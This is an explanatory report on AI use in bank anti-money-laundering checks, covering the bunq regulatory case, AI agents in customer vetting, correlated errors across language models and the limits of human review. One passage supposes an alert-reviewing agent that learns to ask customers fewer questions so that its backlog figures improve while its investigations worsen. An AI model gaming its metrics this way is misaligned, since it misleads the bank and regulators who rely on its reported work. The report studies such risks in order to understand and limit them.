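bunq is an app-based bank in Amsterdam. After an investigation in 2018, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, found that it was breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and in July 2019 ordered it to change its methods. The dispute centred on how a bank should find out why a customer wants an account, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer directly. bunq wanted to infer the answer from data, and bunq (2022) called the regulator's strategy antiquated and ineffective.

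A launderer can easily lie on a form, and behaviour is harder to fake for long. But even a false answer gives the bank something to compare later payments with.

On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled largely for bunq. It accepted bunq's way of establishing the purpose of a customer relationship, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. The press treated the ruling as a victory for AI, for example in DutchNews.nl's *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022). But the tribunal also upheld some of the findings against bunq. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists failures to investigate where customers' money came from, to identify the real owners of companies, and to apply stricter checks to politically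 exposed people, such as ministers.

bunq had won the right to use its method, but not shown that the method worked. DNB was already investigating how well bunq had monitored its customers between January 2021 and May 2022. It fined the bank €2.6 million in May 2025, and that October it rejected bunq's objection.

DNB based the fine on four high-risk customers. Its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025) describes one of them, a flower trader whose profile listed an expected volume of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months, bunq's software had raised many alerts about the account, so staff asked the trader for an explanation. The trader now expected about €1.5 million a month. A bunq analyst called this a "very high amount" but thought the trader's links with suppliers justified it, and recommended clearing the account. The trader had claimed to do business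 with Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia, yet the account showed no payments to or from those countries. Much of the incoming money came from Russia and Belarus, and much of the outgoing money went to the Czech Republic and Lithuania. bunq should have asked more questions, although none of this proves money laundering.

In this case, the software worked as intended, but people failed to follow up on its alerts. It raised no alert for another customer, whose payments were striking for someone so young. For two of the four customers, including the flower trader, it missed some payments while flagging others that were sometimes much smaller.

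bunq argued that combining rules with machine learning had made its monitoring more effective, that no system catches everything, and that it could reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives. For a given model, that is correct, as the table shows. DNB agreed that no system is watertight. But in DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), the regulator replied that a reviewer who opens an alert should look at the customer as a whole. The reviewer could then spot similar payments that had raised no alert, and the bank could use them to improve the software. bunq's analysts had mostly looked only at the flagged payment. This is a sensible remedy for customers with at least one alert, but it would not lead a reviewer to a customer with none.

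The two sides also disagreed about what counts as review. bunq said its analysts had assessed every alert, some in batches, and had chosen from a list of standard reasons when closing them. DNB could not match the batch records to the alerts it had seen earlier. It had found many alerts closed with no explanation or with one it could not follow. Large numbers of alerts from 2021 were apparently still waiting for a customer's answer in mid-2022. DNB thought bunq should have been judging the quality of its checks rather than counting alerts and reports.

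bunq complained that the customer files were unrepresentative. DNB had indeed picked most of the 36 files it examined because something in the data stood out, so the case gives no failure rate for bunq's monitoring. But these were the kind of customers whom the bank was supposed to watch most closely. DNB had selected private customers with the help of an isolation forest, which it ran on bunq's data with the names removed. Its officials then chose among the unusual customers and read their files. A different model, followed by careful reading, could evidently find problems that bunq's own process had missed.

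The case is better evidence of insufficient review than of a failure specific to machine learning. Traditional banks have had similar problems. In July 2026, DNB fined the much larger ABN AMRO €8.5 million for structural shortcomings in its checks on high-risk customers, according to Nieuws.nl's *ABN AMRO krijgt miljoenenboete om antiwitwascontroles* (2026).

### What AI agents do at banks

A scoring model selects customers for staff to review. An AI agent can also do part of the review, for example by collecting company records, searching the news, comparing payments with the customer's profile, and drafting a conclusion.

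Goldman Sachs has worked with the AI company Anthropic on agents that vet new clients. Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC in February 2026 that Anthropic's engineers had spent six months at the bank developing these and other agents. JPMorgan Chase has published figures for its know-your-customer (KYC) work, though they cover automation in general. JPMorgan told investors in May 2025 that it had processed 155,000 files with 3,000 people in 2022 and expected to process 230,000 in 2025 with 20% fewer people. That is about 85% more files per person, but the figures don't show whether the checks improved.

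In July 2025, the software company Nasdaq Verafin announced an AI agent that reviews sanctions alerts and documents its decisions. The company said the agent reduced this review work by more than 80%. Verafin has more than 2,500 financial institutions as customers. If many of them adopt the agent, a flaw in how it assesses names could cause it to wrongly close the same kind of alert at all of them.

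Agents that draft suspicious activity reports leave the final decision to a person, but they still influence it. An investigator who reads a finished draft sees mainly what the agent included, and may miss an unusual payment that they could have found by gathering the evidence themselves.

In the fraud case from the FSB draft, the bank used people differently, to approve rules proposed by an agent that its own engineers had built in three months. A rule may affect millions of payments, so the bank can justify spending hours on it, including testing it on past payments, which is more time than anyone could give a single alert. The approved rule also stays the same until someone changes it, whereas an agent judging each payment afresh might treat two similar ones differently. But analysts approve only what the agent proposes, so they won't see a fraud pattern that it has overlooked.

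Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can also cause harm while doing what it was told. It may take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal, and staff may struggle to spot the resulting problem. For instance, an agent told to reduce a backlog of alerts might learn that they close faster when it asks customers fewer questions. Its investigations would then get worse even as its productivity figures improved.

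### Job cuts and doubts about adoption

Banks are already planning for fewer staff. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* reported that Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI. HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, assuming AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices. Nordea planned to cut up to 1,500 jobs. None of these figures covers compliance staff alone, but compliance is a large part of the back-office work that banks hope to automate.

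Alain Otaegui, a digital finance expert at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, told Insurance Journal that software could already automate KYC checks fully, but that banks should keep at least "some minimum level of human on the loop". Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wanted people to check the work at several points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. That would require more reviewers than a single final approval, which would limit how many jobs a bank could cut.

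Unions doubt that AI can replace the staff banks plan to dismiss. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance union, saw no correlation between Nordea's announcement and what AI can do. Angelo Di Cristo of UNI Global Union nevertheless expected a large wave of dismissals. Both could be right, because a bank can cut staff before it knows whether the software can do their work. The European Banking Federation expected less disruption and argued that labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions might lead banks to retrain staff instead.

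Banks may have handed over less work to AI than they claim. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption sceptically, because the industry has no clear definition of an agentic bank and no good way to measure the return on its spending. A Bain consultant told Insurance Journal that most financial firms were still experimenting in very narrow areas. Agents were common in the Bank of England's survey, but very few firms let them complete actions with little real-time human involvement. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects supervised agents with limited powers to be the norm in the near term.

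If claims about the use of AI in these checks are exaggerated, fewer decisions depend on the software, so a shared AI fault is less likely for now. But if banks believed their own announcements and laid off investigators too early, cursory reviews would become more likely.

### AI investment and losses at 36 US banking groups

Mihov and McLemore (2025) write in *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* that research had found surprisingly little evidence that AI makes firms' operations more efficient. They looked for hidden costs of AI in banks' operational losses, meaning losses from fraud, mistakes, lawsuits, failed systems and similar events.

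In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used confidential reports that large US banking groups file with the Federal Reserve. The data covered 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 at 36 groups between 2010 and 2018. They measured each group's investment in AI by the share of its US employees whose online CVs showed AI skills.

Groups that invested more in AI lost more relative to their size. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI staff was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median group. The number of very large losses also rose, by 22% to 30% depending on the definition. The increase came mainly from fraud by outsiders, system failures, and problems with clients and business practices (including regulatory violations). The study found no significant effect on processing errors.

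Banks with many losses might hire AI experts to reduce them, which would produce the same pattern. The economists tested for this using differences in where banks had long recruited. Some had hired from universities that turned out to be strong in AI, so they could hire AI staff more easily when demand rose, for reasons that probably had little to do with their losses. The part of AI investment that this hiring history explained also predicted higher losses. In a separate test, later AI investment did not predict earlier losses. These results make a causal effect plausible, though with 36 groups some other difference between them could still be responsible.

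Two findings are more encouraging for automation. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI investment, but the effect then faded, so much of the harm may come from installing new systems and learning to use them. The effect was also weaker at banks with strong risk management, though this result is based on only 17 of the groups, and the researchers had to carry each bank's 2013 rating forward to 2018.

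McLemore and Mihov suggest that reduced human oversight may delay the discovery of problems, but they did not test this. Their measure covers AI staff throughout the bank, not compliance software, and their data end before generative AI. Missed money laundering appears in such data only if it costs the bank money, for instance through a fine. The study is therefore good evidence that adopting AI can be risky for a bank, but it provides little evidence on whether monitoring models catch more criminals.

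Higher losses at individual banks could still affect the financial system. *Operational Risk Is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, Curti and colleagues, 2018) concluded from data on large US banks that operational risk threatens financial stability, although most people treat it as a problem for single firms. If many banks install AI agents in the same few years, their periods of higher losses could overlap.

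### How reliable models are when they repeat a task

Current models are far more capable than those in the 2010–2018 data, but a single test score can make them look more reliable than they are. The FSB draft describes a possible "capability-reliability" gap, in which a system can do a task but not consistently enough to be relied on.

According to the draft, small changes in a prompt's wording can significantly change a language model's output. Testing for this is hard when nobody knows the right answer, as with some alerts, so banks may ask experts to judge the results.

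As a hypothetical example of such a gap, suppose an agent decides 97% of alerts correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on every one of repeated tries. Given 100,000 alerts, it decides 3,000 wrongly in one pass. If 5,000 of the alerts are genuine and the error rate is the same for genuine and harmless alerts, it closes 150 genuine cases and escalates 2,850 harmless ones. That would be an improvement for many human teams.

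At 86% consistency, however, the agent would get 14,000 alerts wrong at least once if the bank repeated them with small changes in wording. If the variants are no harder than the originals, the agent makes no more than 3,000 errors in an average pass, so it can get at most 3,000 alerts wrong every time. Its decisions on the other 11,000 or more depend partly on chance or on details that should not matter. Two customers with nearly identical payments could get different decisions, and the bank might struggle to explain why. People are inconsistent too. DNB thought bunq's choice of which payments to report was largely arbitrary.

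The bank can use the inconsistency by running the agent on each alert several times and sending alerts with conflicting answers to a person. In this example, staff would review 11,000 to 14,000 alerts instead of 100,000, focusing on the cases where the agent was least dependable.

Running the agent repeatedly on the same alerts can't expose the ones it gets wrong every time, and there could be as many as 3,000 of those. To catch them, the bank needs people to check a sample of the decisions on which every run agreed, or a second model that makes different mistakes.

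## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check on the first only if the two make different mistakes. Similarly, the financial system gains little from twenty banks using twenty different models if the models all miss the same crimes. In tests, language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and more capable models do so more often. Buying from different suppliers still helps, but less than the number of suppliers suggests, and it cannot correct errors in data or rules that all the models receive.

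### How to measure shared mistakes

Error agreement is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. Both are wrong on 100 questions, and on 60 of those they choose the same wrong option, so their error agreement is 60%.

Some matches would happen by chance. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so if both models picked a wrong option at random, they would match with probability 1/(k − 1). With four options, this is one third, or about 33 matches in the example. This baseline can be too low, because models may favour certain positions in a list of options, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) warns.

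Many compliance decisions have only two outcomes, such as closing an alert or escalating it. The baseline is then 100%, because two models that are both wrong have only one wrong answer to give. For these decisions, the useful figure is how often both models are wrong about the same case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for it. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

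chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that miss 10% and 5% of laundering cases would both miss the same 5 cases in 1,000 if their errors were independent, and about 25 if the correlation between their errors were 0.3. If the weaker model missed every case the better one missed, both would miss the same 50, so using the weaker model as a check would catch no additional cases.

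### Two large comparisons of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On Stanford University's Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The average there was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction.

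Two models from the same developer had higher error agreement, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where error agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, regardless of who made them.

Separate suppliers can also sell nearly identical models. On Helm, a Google model and one from Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that bought both and used one to check the other would, in effect, have been using a single model.

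Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The researchers calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

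where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account how confident each model was.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. On both sets of test questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The researchers did not establish the cause, though developers presumably train their models on much of the same text.

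Both studies also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each graded model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. An AI system that checks another, as some official proposals envisage, will therefore tend to accept mistakes that it would have made itself.

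### Newer models and financial documents

These were mostly general questions, and the models are now old, but newer models still make many of the same mistakes. *FinGREAT* (2026) compared how 44 models classified 483 passages from financial documents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have been expected to share only two or three (35 × 35 ÷ 483). Some of the passages may have been ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors.

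For all but two passages, at least one of the 44 models was right, but that is little help to a bank that can't tell which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority's answer was correct on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much independent information as two.

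Adding suppliers gives limited protection, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models, and found a larger drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired different model families. But the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model from another family may be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of using a different family.

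Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found that all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, but the gap suggests that an authority that compared suppliers two at a time would underestimate how often they all fail together, which is the outcome that matters most in the twenty-bank example.

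A bank can avoid shared mistakes somewhat better by measuring how models differ than by counting suppliers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the text that 38 models wrote in reply to open-ended prompts, using a compression program to detect shared patterns in how it was put together. They then selected groups of five models that wrote differently from one another. When these groups voted on unrelated test questions, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but a bank could run the same comparison cheaply and without knowing the right answers to its own cases.

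### When every model reads the same incomplete text

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows that models can also make the same mistakes because of the text people give them. Four models searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four received the same selected passages, instructions and rules for accepting an answer.

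When all four models found no limit, they were wrong in about 5% of cases, with a margin of error from 2.5% to 9.2%. Two other AI models read a sample of the reports in full and found 16 such misses, all caused by the shared set-up. In five of them, the clause lay outside the passages the software had selected. In another, all four models found the clause, but it ran across a page break, so a rule that checked quotations against the original text rejected their answers. The error rate was about 1% when counting only the plainest kind of limit.

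Gun treats each model's output as the sum of the truth, an error shared by all the models, and an error specific to that model. Subtracting one output from another removes the truth and the shared error, so comparing models can reveal only their individual errors. When Gun changed one rule so that loan documents attached to the reports also counted, the share of reports with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but the disagreement between any two of the four models changed by at most 0.3 points. Someone checking only for disagreement would hardly have noticed how many limits the earlier rule missed.

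Different AI models can miss the same fault if they all receive the same incomplete records. The missing transaction code at Commonwealth Bank was this kind of fault. If a program had passed on only deposits with the two old codes, models from four suppliers would all have reported that nothing was missing. A bank that wants a second model to catch such a fault has to give it the original records.

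When models have adequate input, their agreement is more reassuring. Gun also asked twelve models from nine developers a broader question about 500 documents. Pairs of models typically departed from a reference reading together 5.5 times as often as chance would predict. But when all twelve models agreed, their answer differed from the reference on only 11 documents. Gun checked these and found that the reference was wrong on seven, the models had missed a clause in two, and the other two were unclear.

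Evidence on money laundering itself is more limited. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) compared seven language models with older machine learning models on synthetic payments. The older models missed 540 of 1,251 laundering transactions, and the language model GPT-OSS-120B flagged 410 of those, or 76%. But it also flagged 87% of the harmless transactions in the sample, so it was not a valuable second opinion. The prompts did not clearly identify which transaction to judge, so the test can't show how well a properly instructed model would complement older models.

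### Kleinberg and Raghavan's monoculture result

Firms that share an algorithm can end up worse off even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with the first pick decided at random. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or using a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together make worse hires than if both had relied on their staff.

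The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff:

1. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm picking second does better with its own staff, because a fresh ranking may put a good candidate first whom the algorithm underrated.
2. As the algorithm improves, there comes a point where the firm does equally well with either method.
3. By then its rival is picking more accurately than its staff used to, so it leaves weaker candidates behind. The firm is worse off than when neither used the algorithm.
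4. With a slightly better algorithm, both firms choose to use it, and both are still worse off.

A small calculation with one of the paper's models of ranking errors suggests how large the effect might be. Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average combined value of their hires falls from 2.483 points to 2.472, less than half a percent. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time, switching makes both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

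The result depends on firms competing for candidates, where a candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the other. Compliance is different because a launderer refused by one bank can apply to the next. Suppose a launderer applies to five banks, each with a check that catches 70% of launderers. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one bank accepts the launderer is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If all five banks share the same check, the chance falls to 30%, so more launderers are kept out of the system, but any who pass are accepted by all five.

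A shared check is worse for honest customers than independent checks. If each of five banks wrongly refuses 2% of them, a shared check shuts 2% out of all five, while independent checks would shut almost nobody out of all five. Using different models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% overstates the harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely, and argues that monoculture can both increase and reduce people's control over their prospects.

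### Danielsson and Uthemann's two claims about compliance

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), the economists Danielsson and Uthemann consider compliance one of the best uses of AI in finance. They judge a task by six criteria: whether there is enough data to learn from, whether the rules stay fixed, whether the aims are clear, whether one official could make the decision alone, whether someone is clearly responsible for misconduct, and how much harm a mistake does. Compliance does well on all six. It has ample data, clear aims and rules that rarely change, and mistakes do little harm. AI is much less suited to a global financial crisis, because there are few past crises to learn from, the authorities change the rules as they go, and a mistake can be catastrophic.

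They also argue that the market for AI could make the financial system more fragile. A good AI system (they call it an "engine") needs computing power, specialist staff and data, which favours large suppliers. Most financial institutions will therefore buy from a few vendors, and so will the authorities. All of a vendor's customers will share the single simplified picture of the financial system in its engine. If a firm does something undesirable on the engine's advice, an authority that uses the same engine may not recognise the misconduct. In their words, mistakes then become "systemic, not idiosyncratic".

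The claim that compliance mistakes do little harm is compatible with the claim that they pose a systemic risk if the first is about individual mistakes. A bank that wrongly clears a shell company does limited harm, and an outsider can catch the error later by checking independently, as AUSTRAC did at Commonwealth Bank and the Dutch central bank did at bunq. If the banks and the authority all rely on the same engine and it wrongly clears such companies, each mistake is still small, but there are far more of them and nobody is well placed to notice. The rating of "small" therefore depends on independent checks, which would be lost if everyone used the same engine.

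The rating is also more convincing for some compliance tasks than for others. It fits threshold reports, where the rule is fixed and anyone can verify the result. But fixed rules do not make detecting money laundering a stable task, because launderers change their methods once they learn what banks look for. Danielsson and Uthemann rate work against crime and terrorism separately, with limited data and moderate consequences of error. Transaction monitoring belongs at least partly in that category.

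The case that shared AI models destabilise the financial system is strongest for trading and lending. Firms that assess risk in the same way may all sell or stop lending at once, and falling prices then make them sell more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also warns that errors compound when similar AI agents keep reacting to a market they share. Failing to catch a money launderer does not move prices in this way, so a shared compliance fault would have to cause a crisis by other means, such as frozen payments or frightened depositors withdrawing their money.

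Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different AI engines from those used by the firms they supervise, and to consult several vendors on important questions. They accept that the engines may then contradict one another. But the tests of error agreement suggest that a different vendor's engine may fail on many of the same cases, so an authority would need to test its engine on cases that the banks' engines are known to get wrong.

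### How much banks' own choices and staff protect them

Banks that buy the same model still run different systems, because each adds its own customer data, alert thresholds and procedures. These can matter more than the model. Gun cites a companion study in which a single model flagged economic shocks in 34% to 89% of a set of company reports, depending on which sections and labels the researcher counted. Two banks with the same monitoring model could likewise produce very different alerts, and one might catch a case that the other missed.

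When banks adjust the same supplier's model, their protection against shared mistakes depends on what each bank changes. Lowering the threshold for alerts catches customers whom the model scored slightly too low. But if the model ranks a certain kind of launderer among the safest customers, no bank can catch them this way without flagging more customers than it can review. A bank might change the ranking by training the model on its own cases or by giving it a type of data that other banks lack. Many banks have too little money and too few confirmed cases to do much of this, and a supplier that markets its product as easy to install will encourage customers to keep the default settings.

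Combining language models with other kinds of software may protect against shared mistakes better than combining language models from different developers. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which is about asset management, recommends using language models from several developers together with conventional programs that follow fixed rules. In a bank, a rule that flags every cash deposit above a limit would still work when all the language models misread the customer's explanation.

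Human analysts also share blind spots, because they take similar courses, read the same official guidance and move between banks. For example, staff at both Commonwealth Bank and TD mistakenly thought they could wait months before reporting the same customer again. Banks that replace analysts with similar models are therefore not giving up fully independent judgement.

People's errors still seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller in a bank, because the models tested were older and compliance analysts probably have more training in common than forecasters in a crowd do.

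Gun describes a test that is closer to document review. Two experts and two models each judged whether 100 replacement passages kept the meaning of the original quotations. The experts disagreed with each other on 17 passages and the models on 14, so neither pair was a perfect standard. But on six of the 86 passages where the models agreed, both experts disagreed with them. If a bank had sent its staff only the passages on which the models disagreed, the staff would not have reviewed those six.

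## How well human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Banks and regulators usually rely on people to catch AI models' mistakes. McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, a study of risk management at UK financial firms, notes that researchers see this human review as fundamental to limiting AI's risks. Experiments only partly support relying on it. People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, and they often accept wrong advice from software that is usually right. They may also lose skill once software does part of their work, though the evidence for this is weaker. Most of these experiments took place in hospitals and psychology laboratories, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to banks.

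### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got almost the same result when volunteers looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did.

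People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Their attention also drifts, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider this the main cause of missed targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the second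 session was a test, so rarity was not the only difference. But they should have tried at least as hard in the clinic, where they thought they were examining real patients.

*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a bank's identity check. In its first part, 91 students each saw 140 pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair on an ID card, and judged whether both showed the same person. Students who saw few mismatches were worse at spotting them than students who saw many. The photographs in each matching pair had been taken on the same day, which made the task fairly easy. In later parts, these photographs were taken at least six months or a year apart, as they would be with a real passport, and the effect of seeing few mismatches was stronger.

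Reviewers do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Reviewers would probably also catch an obvious match with a sanctions list, however rare such matches are. An unusual pattern of payments with a plausible explanation is harder to spot, so rarity may matter more there.

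### Rare crimes in a queue of alerts

In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, fixed rules flagged 500 launderers among 10,490 alerts, or just under 5%. If reviewers missed 30% of those launderers, the bank would catch 350 of its 1,000 launderers instead of 500. The 30% is only an illustration, because reading a customer's file is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture. But Evans and colleagues found the effect of rarity in a working clinic, six years after Fleck and Mitroff had expected it to be small in radiology for that same reason.

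Better software should help reviewers. The model with the medium threshold raised 5,695 alerts, of which 700 (about 12%) identified real launderers. Reviewers would have less work and would see real cases more than twice as often, which might make them more alert to the next one.

The opposite happens if an AI agent closes alerts and people check what it closed. The agent in the earlier example decides 97% of 100,000 alerts correctly and wrongly closes 150 genuine cases. It closes about 92,300 alerts, so a person checking a random sample of them would come across one wrongly closed genuine case in roughly every 615. That is about six times rarer than the targets in Wolfe's experiment. As the agent becomes more accurate, its mistakes become rarer and people find it harder to stay watchful.

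Reviewers may miss rare kinds of crime more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly sees cash-based laundering could similarly become good at recognising it and still miss a scheme that comes up once a year.

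Adding reviewers does not necessarily fix this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person finds a target with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three finds it with probability

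p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent reviewers each catch a case with probability p, a majority vote catches it less often than a single reviewer would whenever p is below one half. A bank would do better to investigate if any one of the three were suspicious. If each reviewer misses 51.1% of cases, all three would miss the same case only 13% of the time (0.511³), though the bank would have many more false positives to investigate. Real reviewers are less independent, because they all get used to the same queue.

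### Accepting wrong advice

In an experiment on automation bias published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students run a simulated flight task in which they monitored a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always correct. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

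The missed events are called omission errors, and the wrong actions are called commission errors. A bank's reviewer makes an omission error by failing to look at a customer because no alert appeared, as happened for years at Commonwealth Bank with the accounts whose type field was blank. A reviewer makes a commission error by closing an alert because an agent wrongly labeled it harmless.

People make commission errors in office work too. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong and gave it to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews, much as an investigator combines payment records with a customer's explanations. Those without AI were right about 84% of the time. Those with it finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right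 (Lijo 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). The result shows that professionals often fail to notice when a task is beyond the tool. It does not measure AI's effect on consulting work in general, because the researchers picked a task that the model was bad at.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. The 2026 paper also tested AI models as reviewers of clinical notes. The models were particularly bad at noticing omissions, and none of five kinds of remedy made them usable for this. The comparison is rough because the doctors did a different task, but it gives some reason to keep people reading AI-drafted suspicious activity reports, where the worst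 mistake may be leaving out a payment.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

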